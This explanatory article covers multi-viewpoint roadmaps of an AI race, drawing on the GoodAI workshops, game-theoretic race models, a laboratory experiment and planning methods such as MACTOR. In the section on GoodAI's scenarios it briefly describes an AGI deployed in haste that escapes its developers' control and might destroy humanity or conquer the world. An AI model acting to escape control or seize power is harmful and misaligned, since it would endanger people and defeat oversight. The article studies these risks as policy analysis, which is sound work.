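# Mapping an AI race from several actors' viewpoints: how it is done, what it reveals and how far it can be trusted

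## What is a multi-viewpoint roadmap of an AI race?

A multi-viewpoint roadmap is a diagram of how a race to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could unfold. Its makers draw a version from the viewpoint of each of several actors, such as a company that builds the technology, a government, an investor and a safety researcher, and then combine the versions. A small group that met in Prague in 2017 proposed the idea, hoping that different viewpoints would reveal events and dangers that a single drawing leaves out.

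In an AI race, several actors each gain by building or deploying powerful AI before the others do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI more strictly, as an AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

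Writers also differ on what counts as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count an actor as racing only if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI first, and by that definition they did not think a race had begun. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that pooled the judgements of 272 experts, uses a looser definition that covers any developers or state-like actors who develop and deploy AI quickly for strategic or economic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. A roadmap needs only the looser definition, since a competitor close behind can lead a company to neglect safety, whatever either of them believes about AGI.

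### A small example

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each a few months away from a working AGI. Both are actors. An actor is any person, organisation, state or AI system whose choices can change the course of the race. Each company can release its system as soon as it works or hold it back for safety tests. A branch is one such choice and the situation it leads to. A roadmap connects situations by the actors' choices, so a reader can trace several courses of events, called scenarios. In one scenario, A holds back, B hears of the delay and releases first.

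A person can tell that story without believing it is likely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) draws on Kahn and Wiener, who described a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events that directs attention to causes and decision points. On this account, a scenario is plausible if it can happen, and planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

To set out the case for racing, which they go on to reject, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome for two such competitors, A and B. Only the order of the scores matters. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A does better by racing whatever B does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 if neither had raced.

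The numbers cover only what each company wants. A viewpoint also includes what an actor believes, can observe and can do, and how far ahead it plans. If A cannot see whether B is still testing, for example, A may release early out of fear even though B is waiting. Company A might also have an investor who needs a return within two years and can stop paying for its work. The investor's map will include that branch from the start, but A's engineers could easily forget it. Including the branch in the merged map, which combines the maps from each viewpoint, adds an ending in which A runs out of money halfway through its safety tests.

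### The Prague workshop

The idea comes from people around GoodAI, a Prague company that the video-game developer Marek Rosa started in 2014 to build AGI. According to GoodAI's *Events* page, its offshoot, the AI Roadmap Institute, was launched at a conference in Barcelona in December 2016. The Institute set out to collect and compare different groups' plans for reaching human-level AI. On 29 May 2017, it gathered six people at GoodAI's head office to discuss the AI race instead. Most worked for GoodAI, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

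Rosa (2017) announced the results that September, and the report on GoodAI's site is dated 2 November. The report is about how to keep AGI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy first. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the Precipice*, expected the first AGI's abilities to grow exponentially, so that others would struggle to catch up with its owner.

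They claim, in a single sentence, that mapping the same problem from various viewpoints "can help reveal new scenarios and risks". Alongside this, they list actors and remark that working through the actors' dilemmas often pointed towards cooperation, as a way to spread safety measures and make the race somewhat less intense.

This is weak support, because the group did not compare a single-viewpoint map with a multi-viewpoint one to see what the extra viewpoints added, or name any scenario they found only by switching viewpoints. One of the report's two example roadmaps, which GoodAI drew before the workshop, mostly follows a single company's dilemmas. In fairness, the group called its work "step 0".

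An actor's planning horizon is worth counting as part of its viewpoint. Each actor may expect AGI at a different date, and a map with near milestones will look very different from one that covers a century. False alarms about AGI could also erode trust between developers, safety researchers and investors. An actor who has stopped believing that AGI might come soon could then misjudge the danger of a rogue group deploying unsafe AGI.

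### Two ways of drawing the map

Afanasjeva and colleagues used two notations. One is a timeline that runs down the page, with an arrow from each state of affairs to the next. Around each state are the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most, with a different shape and colour for each kind. Their example covers the years before anyone has AGI. Readers can quickly see who matters at which stage, but the timeline follows only one sequence of events, so it cannot show what would happen if an actor chose differently.

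The other notation is a branching diagram in which each node is a situation and each link is a decision by one of the main actors, such as a developer, a government or a rogue group. The group's example starts when an imaginary company, C1, has developed the first AGI, and it ends in several outcomes, coloured green for good, red for bad and orange for something in between. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) uses the same colour scheme. The colours reflect the mapmakers' judgements, and other actors might disagree with them. For example, a state that alone controlled AGI might rate that outcome green, while its neighbour rated it red.

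Automated planning, the field of computer science that searches for sequences of actions, has an exact version of the branching diagram. In the form Abdelwahed and colleagues use for scenarios, a state *s* gives a value to every variable on a fixed list. An action *a* has a precondition (when it can occur) and an effect (which variables it changes). If the precondition holds in *s*, a function γ returns the next state, γ(*s*, *a*). A story is a chain of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₘ that starts from the initial state.

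For the two companies, the variables might be "A has released", "B has released" and "A has money". When the investor withdraws, "A has money" becomes false. If "A has money" is a precondition for the choice "A goes on testing", that choice is unavailable in every later situation until somebody else funds A.

Every link in the Prague diagrams has to be somebody's decision, so the makers have to write an accident or an unexpected technical result into one of the situations. The notation used by Abdelwahed and colleagues also allows for "happenings", events that no agent performs, such as the break-up of an oil cartel in their worked example.

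### The table of actors

The workshop also produced a table of the things that a map of the race might contain.

| Heading in the table | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 18 | companies, national governments, private investors, media, religious groups, AI team members |
| Motives | 11 | altruism, security, economic dominance, revenge, ego, mistrust inside teams |
| Actions | 11 | espionage, hype, regulation, technical barriers, global disasters |
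| Interventions | 13 | pulling of funding, nationalisation, theft, going undercover, manipulation of opinion |
| Drivers and disruptors | 5 | partnerships, information sharing, surveillance |

Some of the sorting is rough. Technical barriers and global disasters are hardly actions, and nationalisation appears under two headings. The list of actors is the most useful part because it goes well beyond companies and governments. It also has separate rows for team leaders and team members within the company.

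Later events have supported that choice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories say that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as engineers and researchers from competing firms. A map that treats each company as one actor has no obvious way to represent such a statement.

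The table does not match its 13 interventions to its 18 actors. Presumably investors would pull funding and governments would nationalise companies, while almost anyone could go undercover. Many of the 234 possible pairs make no sense; a religious group, for example, cannot nationalise a company. The table also has no row for AI systems themselves.

Nobody could draw every path that such a list of actors allows. If each of the 18 actors made just one yes-or-no choice, there would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. Scenario workshops produce three to five stories, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, so somebody has to choose which ones. The Prague group said openly that it wanted a few vivid examples.

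### Tokyo and the prize competition

GoodAI and the Institute held a follow-up workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, with 14 participants from Japanese, European, American and Chinese institutions. One exercise there partly supplied the missing connections. According to Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, participants asked what motivates each key stakeholder, what levers it has to promote its goals, and what might give it an incentive to cooperate with the others. Anyone mapping the race from a given actor's position has to answer similar questions first. The written report lists the questions without the participants' answers for each stakeholder, so readers can't tell whether the exercise turned up anything new.

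The Tokyo group sketched two courses that a race to AGI might take. In one, a single actor holds a monopoly and is years ahead of everyone else. In the other, many actors at a similar level advance step by step, much as the Soviet Union and the United States did early in the space race. The participants also listed their assumptions alongside counter-assumptions. For example, they countered the assumption that AGI will take a large, well-funded project with the idea that a few key insights could come from a small group. Their working assumption was that the race in 2017 was towards gradually better narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. They thought a widely recognised winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI would begin possibly 15 years later.

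People began talking about such a race much sooner. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, but they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended both workshops, now calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, quotes the phrase. His warning also applies to mapmakers, because if they start a roadmap with every actor already racing, they adopt a belief held by some of those actors.

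After Tokyo, GoodAI asked the public for ideas on avoiding the pitfalls of an AI race. It did this through a round of its prize competition, the General AI Challenge, which ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, reported 194 registrants from 41 countries and 59 entries. The judges scored the entries on impact, feasibility, integrity, novelty and acceptance (the chance that the actors involved would go along with the idea). Six entries shared $15,000, but the judges found that none was a complete and robust solution.

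According to GoodAI's *Round results*, roadmaps and analyses of the actors were eligible, but the winning entries included a guild for AI engineers, a plan for self-regulation and a theory of international coordination. The judges were comparing remedies, and the competition did not test whether more viewpoints uncover more scenarios.

### Technology roadmaps and forecasts

The word "roadmap" more often means a plan for reaching a technical goal. GoodAI's *Roadmap* page describes one such plan, a 2017 research plan that lists in order the skills an AI would have to acquire on the way to human-level intelligence, each building on earlier ones. The links in that plan are dependencies between skills, regardless of who does the work, while the links on a map of the race are choices. A map of the race can show AGI at the top of the page without explaining how C1 built it. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap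 Institute* page puts the two kinds of roadmap in separate categories, one for how to get to general AI and another for how to keep humanity safe.

A forecast attaches probabilities to events. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50% (estimates have since moved earlier). A roadmap can start from such probabilities, but it doesn't assign any to its own endings. The Prague paper, for example, considers what map one would draw given a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years.

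A forecast is harder to tell apart from a roadmap when it takes the form of a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave *AI 2027* two endings, "race" and "slowdown", so it looks much like a small roadmap with a single fork. But their stated goal is predictive accuracy, and 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published it. Readers can check that prediction against events. They cannot check the Prague maps in the same way, because the makers of a roadmap know that most of its endings will never happen. Leaving out an important possibility does count against a roadmap, because it lowers coverage, the share of the relevant scenarios or risks that an exercise finds. A group could have good coverage and poor forecasts, or the reverse.

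## Why does a map drawn from one viewpoint miss scenarios?

A mapmaker who works from one actor's position usually draws that actor's choices in detail and treats everybody else as background. For example, the roadmap that GoodAI published in September 2018 follows C1, the imaginary company from the Prague diagram, through three scenarios.

### C1's three scenarios

The roadmap begins with a careless race. C1 builds AGI while its competitors are still trying. Anxious about them, it deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the AGI then improves itself too fast for its developers to catch up, the outcome depends on its goals. It might destroy humanity, or some people might merge with it and benefit while others do not. If it improves more slowly, the people whose lives it disrupts push for a safety consortium. C1 joins, and the consortium brings the AGI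 back under control.

In the next scenario, developers work hard on safety but keep most of their research private. They may learn to trust one another by cooperating on low-stakes safety problems, and end up building AGI together in a global body that GoodAI calls "United AI". If they keep working in secret, several AGIs could appear at about the same time because of a leak, because competitors were close behind or because C1 gave its system away. Their owners might then fight for control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 keeps a monopoly instead, it could conquer the world, share the benefits, hoard them, or leave Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

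In the last scenario, narrow AI slowly develops into AGI, companies practise cooperating on the safety of narrow systems, and governments raise money to support people whose jobs disappear.

C1 makes most of the decisions in this account. Rivals can catch up, join a consortium or fight once they have AGIs of their own, but none of them sabotages C1's computers or copies its model during the race. States mainly collect taxes and pay benefits, and none of them nationalises C1, cuts off its chip supply or attacks it. The account has no funders, so nobody can threaten to withdraw money unless C1 releases early. C1's staff appear only as a possible source of leaks, although engineers could also refuse to deploy an untested system, warn the public or leave to start a competitor.

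GoodAI did not aim to show every possible scenario, so a gap is not necessarily a mistake. But a year earlier, the Prague table had listed investors, team members, theft, nationalisation and the withdrawal of funding, and hardly any of these became choices on this map.

### Five causes of omission

The simplest reason is that the map leaves out an actor. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A map with C1 and two or three famous competitors cannot show one of these programmes releasing something dangerous. Maps of a race between the United States and China can have the same gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack other states' AI projects, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

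A map can include every actor and still miss some of what they can do. If a leading American company assumes that its rivals can catch up only by doing their own research or stealing its model's files, its map will omit distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese labs' progress, but a map that omits it will still make the company's lead look safer than it is.

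Some branches depend on facts that only the other side knows. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Senior US officials said the model had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Anyone in Washington who tracked the race by counting chips and data centres would have had little reason to draw a branch in which better algorithms made up for fewer chips. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI firms, rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, so a firm can be ahead for a while without appearing so on anyone else's map.

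A mapmaker can also know what an actor is able to do but misjudge its motives. Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror imaging" for the assumption that the people they study think as they do. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, an encyclopedia article, calls it the most common trap that comes from an analyst's own personality. It credits Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles for CIA analysts, with the first systematic study of such traps.

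Many people at American labs expect AGI to come from software that writes better versions of itself, and an American mapmaker might assume that Chinese labs are pursuing the same thing. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese scientists more often describe an AI that has to learn from the physical world, for example through robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that China's AI strategy puts long-term development goals first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence.

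Mirror imaging can lead analysts to miss real dangers as well as imagine false ones. Qian describes Chinese labs that are automating their own research without calling it self-improvement. One of them, MiniMax, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An analyst who looks only for Silicon Valley's terms could leave these labs' progress off the map.

Finally, two actors may want the same thing but plan over different periods. Qian writes that many American AI executives talk about timelines of months, while the Chinese approach is much slower by design. The slower pace may leave enough time for China's supply of chips to improve. A two-year map from an American company would show China short of chips throughout. It would miss a scenario that a ten-year map from Beijing could include, in which the shortage ends and China's factories give it an advantage in robotics.

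### A rival state that knows less

An invented example shows how a developer can miss a branch even when its own figures are right. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a rival state is deciding whether to attack a developer's data centres. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that the developer will gain a decisive lead, *L* the state's loss if that happens and *C* the cost of acting, including any retaliation. The state acts when

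*p* × *L* > *C*

With *L* = 100 and *C* = 20, the state attacks if *p* is above 0.2. The developer knows from its test results that the true probability is 0.05. That would make the state's expected loss 5, which is below the cost of 20, so the developer draws no attack on its map. But the state can't see the test results. It sees new data centres and a lot of hiring, and estimates *p* at 0.3. That makes its expected loss 30, so it attacks.

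The developer could have tried to take the state's viewpoint and still missed this. If it imagines itself in the state's position but keeps its own knowledge, it will multiply 100 by 0.05 again. It needs to ask what the state would believe given only what the state can observe. The map would then also show two ways to avoid the attack. The developer could let inspectors see enough to bring *p* below 0.2, or harden its data centres until the state would lose more than 30 by attacking.

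The rule assumes that an attack always works. If an attack had a 50% chance of stopping the developer, the state would attack only above *p* = 0.4, so an estimate of 0.3 would not be enough.

AI Frontiers describes a realistic version of the same mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers facing threats on this scale have sometimes started preventive wars.

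In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This suggests adding a branch to the map in which the leader attacks.

Delaney also counts lesser actions, such as cyberattacks and sabotage, and gives higher numbers. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence and, if China does expect this, a 60% chance that it will act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore 42%. The branch belongs on the map even if Burdette and Demelash are right.

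### The race seen from above

An analyst might try to avoid these omissions by modelling all the actors at once from outside the race. The best-known attempt is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team gains little by cutting safety when μ is large, because capability matters most, but it can win by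 taking risks when μ is small.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Take the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when

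*s* = μ / (*en*)

If this is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams makes *n* larger and *s* smaller. *s* falls because each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take risks because they would probably lose if they played safe. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

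For example, suppose Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader sets *s* at 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind also gives it 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the narrow lead leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

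Setting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Enmity matters a lot as well. If it falls to 0.5, the 60% in the top row falls to 20%.

However, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. And when μ and *e* are both low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

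More information can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in the example of the rival state it would have prevented an attack. The results differ because the actors have different options. The teams in the model can only choose how careful to be. They can't attack one another, so better information can't prevent a mistaken attack. An analyst looking from above can leave out an option just as easily as a company can.

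The analyst also gives every team the same picture of the race. The teams may not know one another's capabilities, but they agree on how many teams there are, how much enmity there is and how much protection a given precaution provides. Rendall and colleagues point out that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Suppose a team believes its precautions give it *s* = 0.9 when they give 0.5. It will release a system with a 50% chance of disaster without having chosen to take that risk. That scenario cannot happen in the model because each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

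In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts worry that teams may skip safety measures if they underestimate the risk, and that overestimating it may lead to overregulation. They also object that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't adapt their strategies as the race goes on.

More recent models still depend on the modeler's assumptions about what the actors want, such as how much winning is worth to Washington and Beijing, and either government might disagree with those assumptions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-round game between the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two players, but argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium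 on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may also be players, but maintains that its main result would hold with more players.

Game theory can represent actors who disagree. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that examines what each of two firms believes about the other's rationality. But the modeller has to supply those beliefs, and finding out what they are still requires looking at the race from each actor's position.

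### Leaders and laggards in the laboratory

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what rational teams would do, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved. The experiment matched 471 people, recruited online, in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5.

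Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. A player who lost the race faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

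The main analysis covers 2,888 choices, from the second round onwards, by 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

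The payoffs may help explain why a 90% maximum risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe move is enough to win and carries a risk of only 10%, a ninth of the maximum. Making that one move is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout and splitting the prize.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high.

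The evidence that laggards take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis did not account for players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers ran these analyses only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

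The players' response to their opponent is the more useful finding for a mapmaker. If companies behave like these players, predicting what C1 does requires knowing both how cautious it is and what its rival has just done. A map drawn from C1's viewpoint alone shows few of the rival's moves.

But companies may not behave like these players. The participants were anonymous, played for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5. After every round they saw their opponent's move, progress and accumulated risk, which AI companies can hide from one another. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could also hurt rivals and bystanders. Players who fell behind could not attack the leader, although losing teams have done so in role-played races.

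Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) accept in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up co-written by Fernández Domingos and Han, that the game does not fully model a real AI company. They value it because it lets researchers change one thing at a time. The game can suggest branches to draw, such as one in which a company drops its safety tests because a rival has just dropped its own, but it can't show how often real companies would do this.

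## How is a multi-viewpoint roadmap built and used, step by step?

The Prague group published two notations and a table of actors, but no instructions for combining maps from different viewpoints. Older planning methods supply most of the missing instructions. MACTOR, which the French futures researcher Michel Godet introduced in the late 1980s, compares what actors want and how much power they have over one another. Technology roadmapping began at Motorola in the 1970s as a way to plot products and research on one chart against time. In SODA (Strategic Options Development and Analysis), which Colin Eden developed at the University of Bath, facilitators draw a separate map of each participant's thinking and then combine the maps.

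The nine steps below combine these methods. Nobody has tested the sequence from start to finish, but a small team could follow it in a few days of meetings.

| Step | What the team does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix one question and a time span | Technology roadmapping |
| 2 | List the actors | MACTOR |
| 3 | Write a one-page sheet on each actor's goals, beliefs, levers, information and limits | MACTOR for goals, levers and limits; beliefs and information are additions |
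| 4 | Draw each actor's map separately | SODA |
| 5 | Merge the maps | SODA |
| 6 | Mark each branch that appears on only one map | An addition, similar to a rule at Motorola |
| 7 | Check that the branches fit together | Scenario planning |
| 8 | Name early signs to watch for | Scenario planning |
| 9 | Test a plan against the merged map and revise it | Scenario planning |

### MACTOR

*Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, explains MACTOR with an example about air transport around Paris that has six actors: aircraft manufacturers, scheduled airlines, charter airlines, the state, the Paris Airport Authority and local residents' associations.

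The group starts with a table that has a row and a column for every actor. Each actor's aims go in the cell where its row and column meet, and the other cells in its row list what it can do to each of the other actors. People seldom reveal their own strategy, so Arcade and colleagues advise interviewers to ask each actor about the others instead.

Next, the group records each actor's stance on each objective as +1 (in favour), −1 (opposed) or 0 (neutral). It then counts how often each pair of actors agrees and disagrees. Some agreements are surprising. The residents wanted stricter noise rules so they could sleep, and the aircraft manufacturers could support the same rules because airlines would have to replace their old, noisy planes.

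The group also scores each actor's direct influence on every other actor from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong). Influence can pass through a third party, so the total influence of actor *i* on actor *j* is

total(*i*, *j*) = direct(*i*, *j*) + Σₖ min[direct(*i*, *k*), direct(*k*, *j*)]

where *k* stands for each possible go-between in turn. The formula uses the smaller of the two scores because an indirect route is only as strong as its weaker link. With these indirect routes included, the residents' associations had more influence than any actor except the state. They could not do much to an airline themselves, but they were voters and the state listened to them.

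Arcade and colleagues combine influence and dependence into a single power score with an average of 1. The state scored 1.38 and the charter airlines 0.45. They conclude that the airport had little to gain from allying too openly with the charter companies, which were struggling by the end of 1989. This is poor evidence that MACTOR can predict anything, because the original studies date from the 1970s and Godet's group redrew the table of actors from memory after it knew what had happened to the charter airlines.

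MACTOR also produces a snapshot. It ends with questions about how the balance of power might change, and the scenarios have to come from another source. Its tables don't record what an actor believes or can observe. In the earlier example of the rival state, a MACTOR table could show that the state wanted to stop the developer and had the means, but not the mistaken estimate that led to the attack. The sheets in step 3 therefore need extra entries for beliefs and information.

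### Linstone's three perspectives

Harold Linstone, a systems scientist who had spent more than 20 years in industry, thought planners relied too much on models and data. In *Multiple Perspectives*, Linstone (1989) recommends looking at any problem from three perspectives. The technical perspective is the engineer's approach of defining the problem, measuring it and finding the best solution. The organisational perspective covers procedures, bargaining, loyalties and who will get the blame. The personal perspective covers one individual's ambitions, fears and intuition.

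The technical, organisational and personal perspectives are different ways of looking at the same actor. A safety team, for example, has a technical question about how often the model fails its tests and an organisational question about who must sign the release form, while one of its engineers may be wondering whether to resign. A sheet that covers only the test results will miss that possible resignation. Linstone advises planners to look especially for people who might act outside their official role, and warns that some key people do not appear on any organisation chart.

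The perspectives also have different planning horizons, which Linstone describes as far for the technical, intermediate for the organisational and usually short for the personal. A company can therefore have a ten-year research plan, an annual budget and a chief executive worried about next month's board meeting. Linstone's *The Multiple Perspective Approach* says that the technical perspective usually dominates planning, while the other two dominate decisions and actions. Even if engineers working alone forecast the technology correctly, their roadmap could easily be wrong about what the company does with it.

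Adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. Linstone points out that an engineer, an economist and a computer analyst will probably all spend most of their time on the technical perspective, so an engineer, a lawyer and a businessman would make a better team. Linstone also prefers interviews to questionnaires, because a casual aside can be as useful as an answer.

Linstone compares the decision maker to a jury that hears several witnesses and has to reach its own verdict. He advises analysts to present the perspectives separately, perhaps with a trial version of how they fit together. This is good advice for roadmaps too, because including the five original maps with the merged one lets readers check what the merging has changed.

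Linstone admits that nobody can prove a set of perspectives is the right one, and writes that "we cannot expect scientific validation." The evidence that each perspective yields insights the others can't comes from case studies.

### Technology roadmapping

*Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020) describes the usual technology roadmap as a chart with time along the bottom and several layers above it. The top layer shows the reasons a company needs to act, such as a change in its market. The middle layer shows what the company will make, and the bottom layer shows the technology, skills and money it will need. A car-radio maker could use the chart to see that a product due in year four depends on research that has to start in year one.

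A race map can use a roadmap's time axis, with a separate layer for each actor. This makes differences in planning horizons easy to see. For example, an investor's layer might stop after two years while a government's continues for ten.

*An architectural framework for roadmapping* (Phaal and Muller, 2009) recommends no more than five to eight sub-layers in any layer of a roadmap, because too much structure can constrain what participants think of. It suggests having a small group design the chart before others join in, and spending only a day or a few days on the first version. In Cambridge's T-Plan process, 8 to 12 people produce a draft in four workshops, according to IfM Engage's *Technology roadmapping*.

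Users value roadmapping mainly for building consensus between departments that are supposed to be on the same side. This suits a race badly, because competing companies and hostile states are not on the same side, and a team that negotiates until everyone accepts every branch will probably lose the unusual ones. Motorola addressed this problem even within one company by requiring a "minority report" alongside each roadmap, so that people who disagreed could record their view.

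### Starting from variables instead

Many scenario builders start with conditions in the world and fill in the actors later. Blanchard finds in *The futures of the air transportation system* that current methods for generating scenarios mostly focus on key variables and overlook stakeholders and their choices.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used two variables to build one of the most detailed sets of AI scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The first variable is whether AI that automates research makes progress fast or progress is gradual. The second is whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several.

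CFG started with 25 variables and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Each was a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 (2⁹) possible combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised the stories with a panel of 20 experts. It did not assign probabilities to the stories.

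This approach is good for finding events that nobody chooses. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, a company called FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. In the other, the run works, a competitor releases a similar model openly, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. A team that thought only about actors' choices could have missed that the ending depends on whether the run succeeds.

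Variables are worse at representing mistaken beliefs. CFG ruled out an escalating rivalry between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become such a high national security priority without that automation. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But a government could start an arms race because it wrongly believes its rival has automated research, and the variable only represents whether the automation exists.

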